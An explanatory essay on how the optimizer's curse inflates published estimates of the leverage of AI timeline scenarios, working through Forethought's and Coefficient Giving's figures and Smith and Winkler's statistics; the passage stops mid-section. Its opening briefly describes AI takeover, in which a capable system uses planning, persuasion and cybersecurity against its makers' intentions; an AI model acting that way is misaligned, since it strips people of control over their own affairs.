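# The optimizer's curse in estimates of the leverage of AI risk scenarios

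## What it means to say that an AI scenario has high leverage

People who work on AI risk have to decide which scenarios to prepare for. AI systems might take over all of AI research within a year or so, or not until the 2040s, and a plan that suits one case can be nearly useless in the other. For example, a program that draws high-school students into AI safety work will have produced few researchers by the end of 2027. One way to choose is to estimate how likely each scenario is and how much leverage it has, meaning how much a given effort would achieve if the scenario came true.

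### AI takeover and timelines

Much of this work aims to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world's affairs and people can no longer take it back. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* explains the worry that a highly capable system might pursue an objective in ways that conflict with what people intended, and that skill in planning, persuasion and cybersecurity would give it more ways to do so. Writers use the word "takeover" loosely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes between the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, the point at which AIs are visibly in charge, and the death of everyone.

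How likely any of this is remains in dispute. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records about a related event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the resulting report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. These figures are only a rough guide to the chance of a takeover, since a takeover might kill few people and a catastrophe on that scale could also begin with people misusing AI.

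"Timelines" are estimates of how long AI will take to reach some milestone, and here too the choice of milestone matters. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave dates for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, gave a median date of mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland gave a median of mid-2030. Three months earlier, both medians had been more than a year later.

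A few weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. According to its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 25% chance that it happens after 2065. The median date is later than 2028 partly because AGI is a harder milestone.

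But not all of it does. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported after 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress by much. That milestone is fairly close to what the institute means by AGI. Multiplying the median expert's two figures (80% and 25%) gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, more than a decade later.

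The institute ran its survey before the METR report, so its experts may have changed their views since. Others who have seen the report are less sure than Lifland and his colleagues. Mowshowitz, for example, puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google usage data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the aggressive forecasts imply. Outsiders also can't easily check the METR estimate, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported.

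### The definition of leverage

People who disagree this much about dates can still ask what we could achieve if a given date turned out to be right. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy, conditional on a given timelines scenario. It considers three scenarios, in which AI systems fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2027 (short timelines), 2035 (medium) or 2045 (long). These overlap as worded, since "by the end of 2035" includes 2027, so they have to be treated as separate periods before anyone can give each its own probability.

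Leverage is conditional on the scenario happening, so it doesn't depend on how likely the scenario is. A very improbable scenario can therefore have very high leverage. A scenario also has leverage only relative to a strategy. Forethought illustrates this by comparing people with money. A researcher who knows the field well and can start today may be able to do a lot before 2027, whereas a funder with tens of billions of dollars would struggle to find projects that could use the money in time. A claim such as "short timelines are high-leverage" is incomplete unless it specifies who is acting and what they are doing.

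MacAskill and Taylor also take the impact itself apart. Work against takeover has an impact equal to

reduction in the probability of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover.

The second factor, the value of the future without takeover, is easy to forget. Cutting takeover risk by two percentage points in a scenario where that future is worth 50 units does as much good as cutting it by one point where that future is worth 100. Other work tries to improve the future that follows if people avoid a takeover, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Its impact is the improvement in value multiplied by the probability of avoiding takeover. In both cases, leverage is a product of quantities that someone has to guess.

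### Ranking scenarios by probability times leverage

Using leverage to make a decision also requires the concept of expected value, which is the average of an uncertain prospect's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A ticket with a 20% chance of paying $100 and an 80% chance of paying nothing has an expected value of $20, although no single ticket pays $20.

The expected value of a strategy is the sum, over all scenarios, of each scenario's probability times what the strategy would achieve there. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney says that in principle people should weight the impact of their actions across all timelines by likelihood. He adds that people have given far more attention to which timelines are likely than to where they can have more impact.

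Many strategies pay off mainly in one scenario. For them the sum shrinks to a single term, which serves as a score for the scenario:

score = probability of the scenario × leverage in that scenario.

The ranking rule is to prepare for the scenario with the highest score, which is its probability times its leverage. Suppose one scenario has a probability of 50% and a leverage of 1, so it scores 0.5, and another has a probability of 20%. The 20% scenario scores 0.2 if its leverage is also 1, 0.4 if its leverage is 2, 0.5 if it is 2.5, and 0.6 if it is 3. In general, the less likely scenario ranks higher only if its leverage advantage is larger than the ratio of the two probabilities, here 50/20 = 2.5. A 5% scenario would need more than ten times the leverage to rank above the 50% scenario.

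Forethought's note compares scenarios by leverage alone, but MacAskill and Taylor also warn that a scenario's much higher probability can outweigh its lower leverage.

### Why leverage comes in multiples, and why the logarithm suits it

Leverage has no natural unit. One could measure it in lives, percentage points of risk, or some measure of the value of the whole future, and each choice would give different numbers. The lack of a unit does not matter for ranking, because doubling every leverage figure doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged. Only the ratios between scenarios matter, so the usual practice is to give one baseline scenario a leverage of 1 and state the others as multiples of it.

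Subtraction is an awkward way to measure errors in multiples. If the true multiple is 1, a guess of 3 is three times too high and a guess of one third is three times too low. These seem like equally large errors, but subtraction gives an error of 2 for the first guess and only two thirds for the second.

Taking logarithms removes the asymmetry. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the logarithm of one third is about −1.10, so the two mistakes now have equal size and opposite sign. A doubling adds 0.69 to the logarithm whether it takes the multiple from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. Since leverage is a product of guessed quantities, errors in the risk reduction and in the value of the future add up on the logarithmic scale. Similarly, the logarithm of the score used for ranking is the logarithm of the probability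 plus the logarithm of the leverage. On this scale, the 20% scenario starts 0.92 (the logarithm of 2.5) behind the 50% scenario, so the logarithm of its leverage must be at least 0.92 higher for it to catch up.

The logarithmic scale cannot represent an effort that would achieve nothing in some scenario, or one that would make things worse, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm.

### Noise, bias and standard deviation

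A leverage estimate is a person's guess at a scenario's true leverage, and its error is the difference between the two. If many equally well-informed people independently estimated the leverage of the same scenario, some estimates would be too high and others too low. The estimates would be unbiased if their errors averaged to zero over many such attempts, but individual estimates could still be badly wrong.

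Noise is the scatter of the errors, and the standard deviation, written σ, measures its typical size. It is the square root of the average squared error. If the true multiple is 2 and four people guess 1, 1, 4 and 4, their errors on the logarithmic scale are −0.69, −0.69, 0.69 and 0.69. The average is zero, so the group shows no bias, and σ is 0.69, which corresponds to being off by a factor of two. If errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of estimates fall within one standard deviation of the truth. With a σ of 0.69, that range is from half to twice the true multiple, and with a σ of 1.10, it is from a third to three times the true multiple.

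Estimates of leverage that are unbiased as logarithms are too high on average as plain multiples. If the true multiple is 1, for example, guesses of 3 and one third have logarithmic errors that cancel out, but the guesses themselves average about 1.67. An expected-value calculation that uses the plain multiples therefore already starts from figures inflated by this bias.

Moderate errors can change a ranking. If the 20% scenario from the earlier example truly has twice the leverage of the 50% scenario, the 50% scenario should rank higher, but an estimate of that ratio above 2.5 reverses the order. If the natural logarithms of such estimates are unbiased and normally distributed with a σ of 0.69, roughly 37% of the estimates will exceed 2.5.

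The probabilities in the score can also be guesses, as AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues. Leverage is harder to check. People will eventually know whether AI systems had automated AI research by the end of 2027, but nobody will ever see what an effort would have achieved in a scenario that did not happen. Even if the estimates are unbiased, choosing the scenario with the highest score tends to select one whose score is too high, an effect that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

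## How rough the published leverage figures are

Most claims about leverage come without numbers. Two sets of published figures, both from 2026, compare leverage across AI timelines, and both come with enough of the working for a reader to judge how far off the figures might be.

### What Forethought estimated

In Forethought's note, MacAskill and Taylor call the benefit of preventing a takeover "takeover impact" and the benefit of improving a future without one "trajectory impact". The most valuable date to prepare for depends on which of the two a person is trying to achieve. They conclude that work against takeover probably has the most leverage if full automation of AI research is two to ten years away, and trajectory work if it is more than ten years away. For work against takeover, direct work does best at the short end of the range and funding at the long end. So anyone who borrows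 a leverage figure from a writer with a different strategy in mind introduces an error.

Their appendix puts numbers on only one ingredient of takeover impact, the value of the future if there is no takeover. They assume that nearly all of this value lies in the chance of a "near-best" future, and they list obstacles that would probably prevent one. They then each guess the probability that humanity gets past each obstacle, given that it has got past the earlier ones:

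- Extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control approximately all of the world's resources.
- Other catastrophes, mainly pandemics and wars between great powers.
- Bad starting values, meaning that too few people have values that would lead them to a near-best future after careful reflection.
- Failures of reflection or aggregation, in which people lock in their values too early, for example, or fail to strike good bargains with people whose values differ.

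Each probability is conditional on the ones before it, so multiplying all four gives the chance of getting past every obstacle. Taylor's guesses for 2027 give 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21. The appendix also has a fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future if humanity gets past all the obstacles. MacAskill and Taylor have no strong view on how it varies with timelines, so they set it to 1 throughout.

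| Probability of avoiding or achieving | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough starting values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding reflection or aggregation failure | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
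| Published result | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both find that the future is worth most if automation arrives around 2035. Taylor values the 2035 future at 1.29 times the 2027 one and 1.93 times the 2045 one, while MacAskill's ratios are 1.54 and 1.58. Someone working against takeover should therefore prefer to prepare for 2027 over 2035 only if they could cut the risk by at least 29% more in the 2027 scenario, on Taylor's figures, or 54% more on MacAskill's.

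One of these ratios contains a mistake. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, and rounding cannot explain the published 0.14. If she meant those four probabilities, her ratio of 2035 to 2045 falls from 1.93 to about 1.75.

### Why two similar answers can both be wrong

Taylor's results are 4.8 times MacAskill's for 2027, 4.0 times for 2035 and 3.3 times for 2045. Most of this gap comes from the probability of good-enough starting values, which Taylor puts at 57% for 2027 and MacAskill at 16%. MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that only people already broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism would qualify.

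The ratios between dates agree much better, to within about 20%. Taylor's probability of good-enough values is between 3.3 and 4 times MacAskill's at all three dates, so the disagreement mostly cancels when one date's figure is divided by another's. Ranking scenarios requires only ratios, but this agreement does not show that the ratios are accurate to within 20%.

If two estimates have independent errors of typical size σ, their difference has a typical size of σ × √2, so dividing the observed difference by √2 gives a crude estimate of the noise, σ. On the logarithmic scale, the two authors' levels differ by about 1.4, which implies a σ of about 1.0, or a typical error of a factor of 2.7. Their ratios differ by only about 0.19, which implies a σ of about 0.13, or a typical error of 14%.

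But this method detects only errors that the two authors don't share. Suppose the unexamined fifth factor is really half as high in 2035 as in 2027. Both ratios of 2035 to 2027 would then be twice as high as they should be, and comparing Taylor's column with MacAskill's would not reveal the error.

The two authors work from the same list of obstacles and the same formula. Both think that the United States will probably lose much of its lead over China on longer timelines. MacAskill gives the United States a 95% chance of beating China to AGI in the 2027 scenario, 80% in the 2035 scenario and 50% in the 2045 scenario. Both put the chance of extreme power concentration at about 50% if China comes to dominate. MacAskill also credits Taylor with one of the arguments behind his figures for reflection failures. A reader who sees no reason to expect the United States to lose its lead would reject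 a premise of both columns. Two forecasters from different organizations, working from different models, would probably have disagreed by much more than 20%.

Even Taylor and MacAskill do not always agree on ratios. The published results imply that Taylor considers a 2027 future 1.5 times as valuable as a 2045 future, while MacAskill considers them nearly equal, with a ratio of 1.02.

### How easily the ranking could reverse

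Taylor describes her numbers for three of the four obstacles as "illegible guesses". MacAskill says he is particularly unconfident about his figures for reflection and aggregation. Before the calculation, both expected the future to be worth more on longer timelines. Afterwards they found this far from obvious, and they warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have given the 2027 future the highest value.

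The numbers support that warning. If Taylor had given the 2027 future a 65% chance of good-enough values instead of 57%, and a 58% chance of avoiding reflection and aggregation failures instead of 50%, its figure would have been 0.278, slightly above her unrounded 2035 figure of 0.275. She calls both of these inputs guesses.

Comparing 2027 with 2035 requires four guesses about values and reflection, two for each date. Suppose each has an independent error with a σ of 0.13 on the logarithmic scale, so that a guess of 57% typically means a truth between 50% and 65%. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the logarithm of the ratio has a σ of 0.13 × √4 = 0.26. The logarithm of Taylor's ratio of 1.29 is 0.25, so modest errors in the inputs can produce an error in the ratio as large as the difference she was trying to estimate.

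MacAskill and Taylor consider their conceptual point, that people should account for the value of the future at all, more important than the numbers.

### The missing half of takeover leverage

Forethought has no equivalent table for the other factor in takeover leverage, the reduction in takeover risk. MacAskill and Taylor think it plausible that well-informed researchers who can start immediately could reduce risk enough in the 2027 scenario to outweigh the lower value of the future there, but they don't estimate how much these researchers would reduce risk at any date.

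They do quantify one influence on it, the growth of the effective altruism community, which has supplied many of the people and much of the money in AI safety. The community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and they consider it not implausible that similar growth continues for another 10–20 years. From 2027 to 2035, 10% annual growth would multiply the community's resources by 2.1, and 25% would multiply them by 6.0. By 2045 the multiples would be 5.6 and 56, so this input is uncertain by a factor of ten even if growth stays within the historical range. Leverage would not grow in proportion, since the best opportunities may be gone and governments may be spending far more by then, but nobody has quantified those effects either.

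Published estimates of how much safety work reduces risk can look more precise than they are. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) is a mathematical model of how fast to develop AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. In its main scenario, safety research removes 8.3% of the later hazard per month, so a year at that rate would remove nearly two thirds of it. The modelers chose the 8.3%, rather than measuring it, so that their scenario would reproduce a judgment from the AI Futures Project that one particular safety regime would leave a 40% probability of catastrophe. They represented that regime as a 12-month pause, which they acknowledge is a modeling assumption. Any error in the 40% or in that assumption therefore carries over to the 8.3%.

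When one factor in a product is much less certain than the other, it accounts for most of the error. If the ratio of the values of two futures has a σ of 0.26 and the ratio of the risk reductions has a σ of 0.69 (a factor of two), the ratio of their leverage has a σ of √(0.26² + 0.69²) = 0.74. Knowing the values of the two futures exactly would reduce that only to 0.69.

### The DIAL distribution

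The other set of timeline figures covers leverage as a whole. It comes from *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026), a June 2026 post on the Substack of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. The post proposes that people planning around AI use a "DIAL distribution", short for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". Decision importance is the share of the important decisions about AI that people will make in a given period. tlevin multiplies each period's share by a leverage multiple and rescales the products to add up to 100%.

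| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiple | Product | DIAL share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 0.45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 0.13 | 13% |

Applying the multiples moves the period before 2029 from the smallest share to the largest, and the period after 2036 from the largest to the smallest.

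Neither column of inputs is well supported. The decision-importance shares are approximate figures that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed in a conversation, and they are not probabilities of a scenario. If people can achieve more in a period because its decisions matter more, his shares may already reflect some of that, and applying a leverage multiple could count it twice.

The multiples come from an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. tlevin describes them as a crude reuse of the median answers to "a slightly different question" and writes that "quite possibly these are totally wrong". The post doesn't give the wording of that question or the spread of the answers. A median of 3 could come from answers that all lay between 2 and 4 or from answers that ran from 0.1 to 100, and the wider spread would justify much less trust in the median.

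The author adds that the arguments for higher ratios seem about as good as the arguments for lower ones. The author is claiming that the figures lean in neither direction, but doesn't say how far off they could be. An error in just one multiple matters a great deal. If the true multiple for the period before 2029 is 1.5, the period's share falls from 44% to 28%, and if it is 6, the share rises to 61%.

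Readers might act on these numbers. The post gives a deliberately simplified example of a person deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would raise their yearly impact by 40% until 2036. Without leverage multiples, skipping the degree captures 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of decision importance and taking it captures (25 + 20) × 1.4 = 63, so the degree is slightly better. With a multiple of 3 for the years before 2029, skipping it captures 90, so the degree is much worse.

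The two options tie at a multiple of 1.2, so the advice against the degree holds unless the estimate of 3 is at least 2.5 times too high, an error of 0.92 on the logarithmic scale. The likelihood of an error that large depends on σ, which the post does not provide.

The DIAL multiples can be compared only loosely with the Forethought calculation, because the periods don't line up exactly. If the 2035 future is worth 1.29 to 1.54 times as much as the 2027 future, then work against takeover can have three times as much leverage in 2027 only if it reduces risk by 3.9 to 4.6 times as much as it would in 2035. MacAskill and Taylor think that direct workers who are ready to start might reduce risk by more in 2027, but nothing they write supports a figure that high. For funders, they lean toward 2035, so a multiple of 3 for short timelines would point in the wrong direction. Some of this disagreement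 may be real, since leverage depends on who is acting and the example in the post is about a career. Still, a funder looking up "the leverage of short timelines" could find a multiple of 3 in one place and an argument for less than 1 in another.

### Other axes and the surveys

Published leverage multiples for other ways of dividing up the future seem to be even scarcer. People argue that work matters more if the risk is high, or that it matters more if aligning AI with human intentions turns out to be moderately difficult, but they usually don't give numbers.

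The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the risk of catastrophe at 10% with rapid AI progress and 2% with slow progress. Someone who expects to remove the same fraction of the risk in either case would then have five times the leverage in the rapid scenario. But if rapid progress leaves so little time that the person could remove only a fifth as large a fraction, the advantage disappears.

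Forecasters also disagree about the size of the risk. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* quotes the report on the XPT, a forecasting tournament that gave AI experts and people with strong forecasting records an incentive to persuade one another. After months of debate, the AI experts still gave much higher estimates of the risk of extinction from AI than the forecasters did, and the organizers described the failure to converge as a puzzle. Such disagreements affect the leverage of risk reduction far more than that of trajectory work. If the risk is 10% rather than 2%, the most that anyone could achieve by reducing it is five times as large, but the chance of avoiding it falls only from 98% to 90%, which barely changes the leverage of trajectory work.

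Expert surveys about particular projects, rather than scenarios, give some indirect evidence of the size of the errors. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate research areas in AI reliability and security for importance and tractability, meaning how easy it is to make progress. The ratings in its list of important but difficult areas rest on very few answers. For example, work on the limits of reasoning in language models got the maximum 5.00 for importance from three people. If individual ratings typically scatter by one point, an average of four has an error of about 0.5. The gap between two such averages has an error of about 0.7, so areas with gaps from 1.00 to 1.57 could easily swap places. The scores also don't convert into multiples, since nobody knows how much more a project rated 4 achieves than one rated 2.

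*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports a survey in which a blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to value various outcomes as multiples of the value of one additional technical researcher graduating from a training program such as MATS. The blogger kept 50 of the 61 responses, dropping most of the others because the respondent failed a comprehension question. The median answer implied that one additional researcher was worth as much as $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker. The blogger warned that this median came from a wide range of estimates and recommended the results only as a very rough starting point.

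Comments on the survey help explain why the range is wide. One reader found it extremely implausible that respondents valued a 5% improvement in US AI policy at only about $8 million. Another replied that almost any clarification of "5%" would drastically change their own estimate. A third wrote that researchers who fit the same description in the survey might differ in impact by a factor of more than 10,000.

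That last figure describes real differences between researchers, but a respondent who knows only the description can't tell which researcher they are valuing, so for them the differences act as error. If the 10,000-fold range runs from two standard deviations below the middle to two above, then σ is 2.3, which corresponds to an error of a factor of ten. The figure is one commenter's impression, and it concerns researchers, whose impact may vary much more than the leverage of timelines does.

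I have found no survey that reports the spread of people's leverage estimates for different AI scenarios, so any σ for those estimates is a judgment.

The gap between Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates implies a σ of 0.13, which is almost certainly too low because it leaves out every error they share. A σ between 0.69 and 1.10, meaning that estimates are typically off by a factor of two to three, seems more reasonable. At 1.10, a published multiple of 3 is only one standard deviation from no difference in leverage.

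## Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Suppose that short, medium and long timelines are equally likely, and that a researcher's work would achieve the same in each, so every scenario has a true leverage of 1. The researcher doesn't know this and guesses 3 for short timelines, 1 for medium and one third for long. On the logarithmic scale, the three errors cancel out. But the researcher will prepare for short timelines because that guess is the highest, and it is three times too high. If another guess had been the highest, the researcher would have chosen that scenario and probably overestimated it instead.

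Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved that it is general. People who take estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one should expect that option to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Smith and Winkler define an option's true value as the value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would give. A real estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting project, while finding the true value would cost millions. A scenario's true value is the leverage that someone would calculate if they could work through the scenario completely. "Disappointment" is the estimate minus the true value. It exists even if nobody ever learns the true value, which matters here because nobody will learn a scenario's true leverage.

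*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes two earlier accounts of the effect. Keith Brown wrote in 1974 that when a company considers many investment projects and carries out only a few, the revenue from those few will tend to fall short of the projections, even if the projections are unbiased across all the projects considered. In 1984 Harrison and March called this gap "postdecision surprise" and showed that it arises in any decision with great uncertainty or many alternatives. Thaler applies their result to a university department hiring a professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better its new professor will be, and the more likely that professor is to fall short of the department's expectations.

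### The proof

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the option people choose, the one with the highest estimate, with the option that is truly best. The two may differ.

1. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate. Otherwise people would have chosen the best option.
2. The best option's estimate is right on average, because every estimate is unbiased.
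3. The best option is worth at least as much as the chosen option, by definition.

Together, these steps give

average estimate of the chosen option ≥ true value of the best option ≥ average true value of the chosen option.

The expected disappointment is the difference between the two ends of this chain, so it can't be negative. It is positive if noise ever gives a worse option a higher estimate than the best one.

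The highest estimate tends to be too high even when every estimate is unbiased. If someone repeated all the estimates many times, the best option would stay the same, so the errors in its estimates would average out. But the errors change which option is chosen from one repetition to the next, so the chosen option's errors don't average out.

The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent, to follow a bell curve, or to have the same size for every option, and it makes no assumption about how much the options really differ. It also doesn't show that people should have chosen something else. If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice, though that estimate tends to be too high.

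The estimates of the rejected scenarios are too low on average, because the errors across all the scenarios average to zero and the highest estimate is too high on average. Both biases exaggerate the difference between the chosen scenario and the rejected ones.

### How large the error is

Smith and Winkler start with options of equal value, whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation, σ. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, so with three options, the chance that all are too low is one in eight. The highest estimate is therefore too high seven times out of eight, and on average it is too high by 0.85σ.

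The error grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. It is 0.56σ for two options and 1.54σ for ten. For thirty, it is around 2σ, according to a textbook by Russell and Norvig quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011).

If guesses are typically off by a factor of 3, σ is 1.10 on the logarithmic scale. For three equally leveraged scenarios, the expected disappointment is 0.85σ, or 0.85 × 1.10 ≈ 0.93, which is the logarithm of 2.5. The one with the highest estimate will therefore look about 2.5 times as leveraged as it is. A shortcut is to raise the typical error factor to the power of 0.85, which gives 3^0.85 ≈ 2.5.

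| Number of equal options | Expected disappointment, in units of σ | Overstatement if guesses are off by a factor of 2 | Overstatement if guesses are off by a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.9 times | 5.4 times |
| 30 | about 2.0 | about 4 times | about 9 times |

The overstatements in this table are geometric means, which average the logarithms and then convert back. The plain average is higher because a few very large guesses pull it up. For three scenarios and a factor of 3, it is about 3.6 instead of 2.5. Guesses that are unbiased as logarithms would average 1.8 times the true value even without selection, and choosing the highest of three doubles that.

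The two scenarios with lower estimates will each look about 0.63 times as leveraged as they are. So the scenario with the highest estimate will typically seem to have four times the leverage of either alternative, although all three are equal.

This pattern can be hard to distinguish from a real difference, as the DIAL multiples (3, 1, 1 and one third) show. If four periods had exactly the same leverage and someone guessed each one with a typical error of a factor of 3, the highest guess would average 3.1, the middle two 1.4 and 0.7, and the lowest 0.3. The published multiples are about as spread out as these guesses, which differ only because of error.

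The multiples may still reflect real differences between periods. Each is the median of several people's answers, so some individual errors will have cancelled out. The multiples also never rise from one period to the next. One would expect that order if people had a reason to think that earlier work matters more, and noise alone would seldom produce it. But a reader who knew only that the highest multiple was 3 would have little evidence that that period was special.

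People can also increase the number of options without noticing. Someone who starts with three timelines, then splits each by whether AI progress is fast or slow and by whether alignment is easy or hard, has twelve scenarios. If all twelve were equally leveraged and the errors were independent, the highest estimate would be about six times the true value.

### Errors that scenarios share

In practice, the errors for different scenarios are often related. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two options of equal value, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and people choose one that is. If the errors always go in the same direction, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the expected disappointment is zero.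 If the errors always go in opposite directions, one estimate is always too high and people always choose it.

Scenarios share some of the errors in their leverage estimates. If Taylor is too optimistic about people's values by the same proportion at every date, the error doesn't affect her ranking. The optimizer's curse depends on the noise that scenarios don't share. For three options of equal value with normally distributed errors, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors reduces the expected disappointment from 0.85σ to 0.60σ. If σ corresponds to a factor of 3, the winner would then look about 1.9 times as leveraged as it is.

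Stating leverage as a multiple of a baseline doesn't remove the problem. The baseline's multiple is exactly 1, so it appears to have no error, but any error in the baseline estimate carries over into the other multiples. If someone underestimates what their work would achieve in the baseline scenario, every other scenario's multiple will be too high. For three scenarios with equal true leverage and independent errors, the highest multiple is still 2.5 times too high.

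### Close rivals and clear leaders

Scenarios with exactly equal leverage are the extreme case. Smith and Winkler also looked at three options with evenly spaced values. Their 2006 figures for the expected disappointment in this case were too low because of a simulation error, which a consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed out. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler 2007) gives substantially larger figures. Ben-Haim's 2019 notes still reproduce the old ones.

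| Gap between neighboring options, in units of σ | Same gap as a leverage ratio, if guesses are off by a factor of 3 | Expected disappointment, 2006 (wrong) | Expected disappointment, 2007 (corrected) | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

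If guesses are typically off by a factor of 3, a gap of one σ means that the best scenario truly has three times the leverage of the next one. Even then, the chosen scenario will look 1.8 times as leveraged as it is, and there is a 27% chance that it is the wrong one. The error almost disappears only when the best scenario leads by three σ, a factor of 27, which is far more than anyone has published for AI timelines.

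The wrong figures match, to within about 0.01, what a simulation would give if it compared the winning estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the chosen one. (Smith and Winkler say only that the simulation contained an error.) If that was the error, the difference between the two columns is the average loss from sometimes choosing a worse option. At a gap of one σ, the winning estimate is on average 0.22σ higher than the best option's true value, and the chosen option is worth 0.32σ less than the best one, so the winning estimate is 0.54σ too high.

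Expected disappointment is a poor guide to the loss from choosing the wrong option. It is highest when the options are equal, but then there is no loss from choosing either one. As the gap between the options grows, choosing the wrong one becomes less likely but leads to a larger loss. By Smith and Winkler's figures, the average loss peaks at about 0.33σ, when the gap is about 0.8σ.

The curse is worst when the options are close in true leverage, and AI timelines may well be. If the true leverage of neighboring timelines differed by a factor of 1.29, like Taylor's values for the 2027 and 2035 futures, and guesses were typically off by a factor of 3, the gap between neighbors would be only 0.23σ and the expected disappointment would be more than 0.8σ, nearly the maximum.

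When scenarios aren't equally likely, the relevant gap is between their scores. If the probabilities are accurate, the scores are exactly as noisy as the leverage estimates.

### The winner's curse in auctions

People often confuse the optimizer's curse with the older winner's curse. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described what happens when several companies bid for the drilling rights to the same land. The oil is worth about the same to every company, but their experts' estimates of its value vary widely. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win.

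Thaler points out that a "cursed" winner may lose money by paying more than the rights are worth, or may make a smaller profit than it expected. The second, milder version is what Smith and Winkler call disappointment.

The highest estimate can be too high even when the average estimate is too low. Thaler describes an experiment in which Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other objects to business students in 48 sealed-bid auctions. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

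The same error can arise in an auction. Suppose three funders each estimate the leverage of a single project, which would pay off only if timelines are short and would achieve the same whoever funded it. The true leverage is 1, their guesses are 3, 1 and one third, and the funder who guessed 3 outbids the others. The arithmetic is the same as before, so over many such auctions the winner's guess would average 2.5 times the true leverage. The researcher estimated several scenarios and picked the highest, whereas here each funder estimates the same project and the auction picks the highest guess.

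A bidder who understands the problem can bid less, though Thaler notes that the best bid is hard to find, because with more competitors a company has to bid more to win, but winning is also stronger evidence that its estimate was too high. The researcher, who has no rivals and no bid to lower, can instead expect less leverage from the chosen scenario than estimated, and perhaps choose a different one if some of the guesses are much noisier than others.

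### Regression toward the mean

Regression toward the mean is the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. It occurs even when no one is choosing among options. Suppose half of all scenarios have a true leverage of 1 and half have a true leverage of 3, and a guess is equally likely to be right, three times too high or three times too low. These guesses are unbiased on the logarithmic scale.

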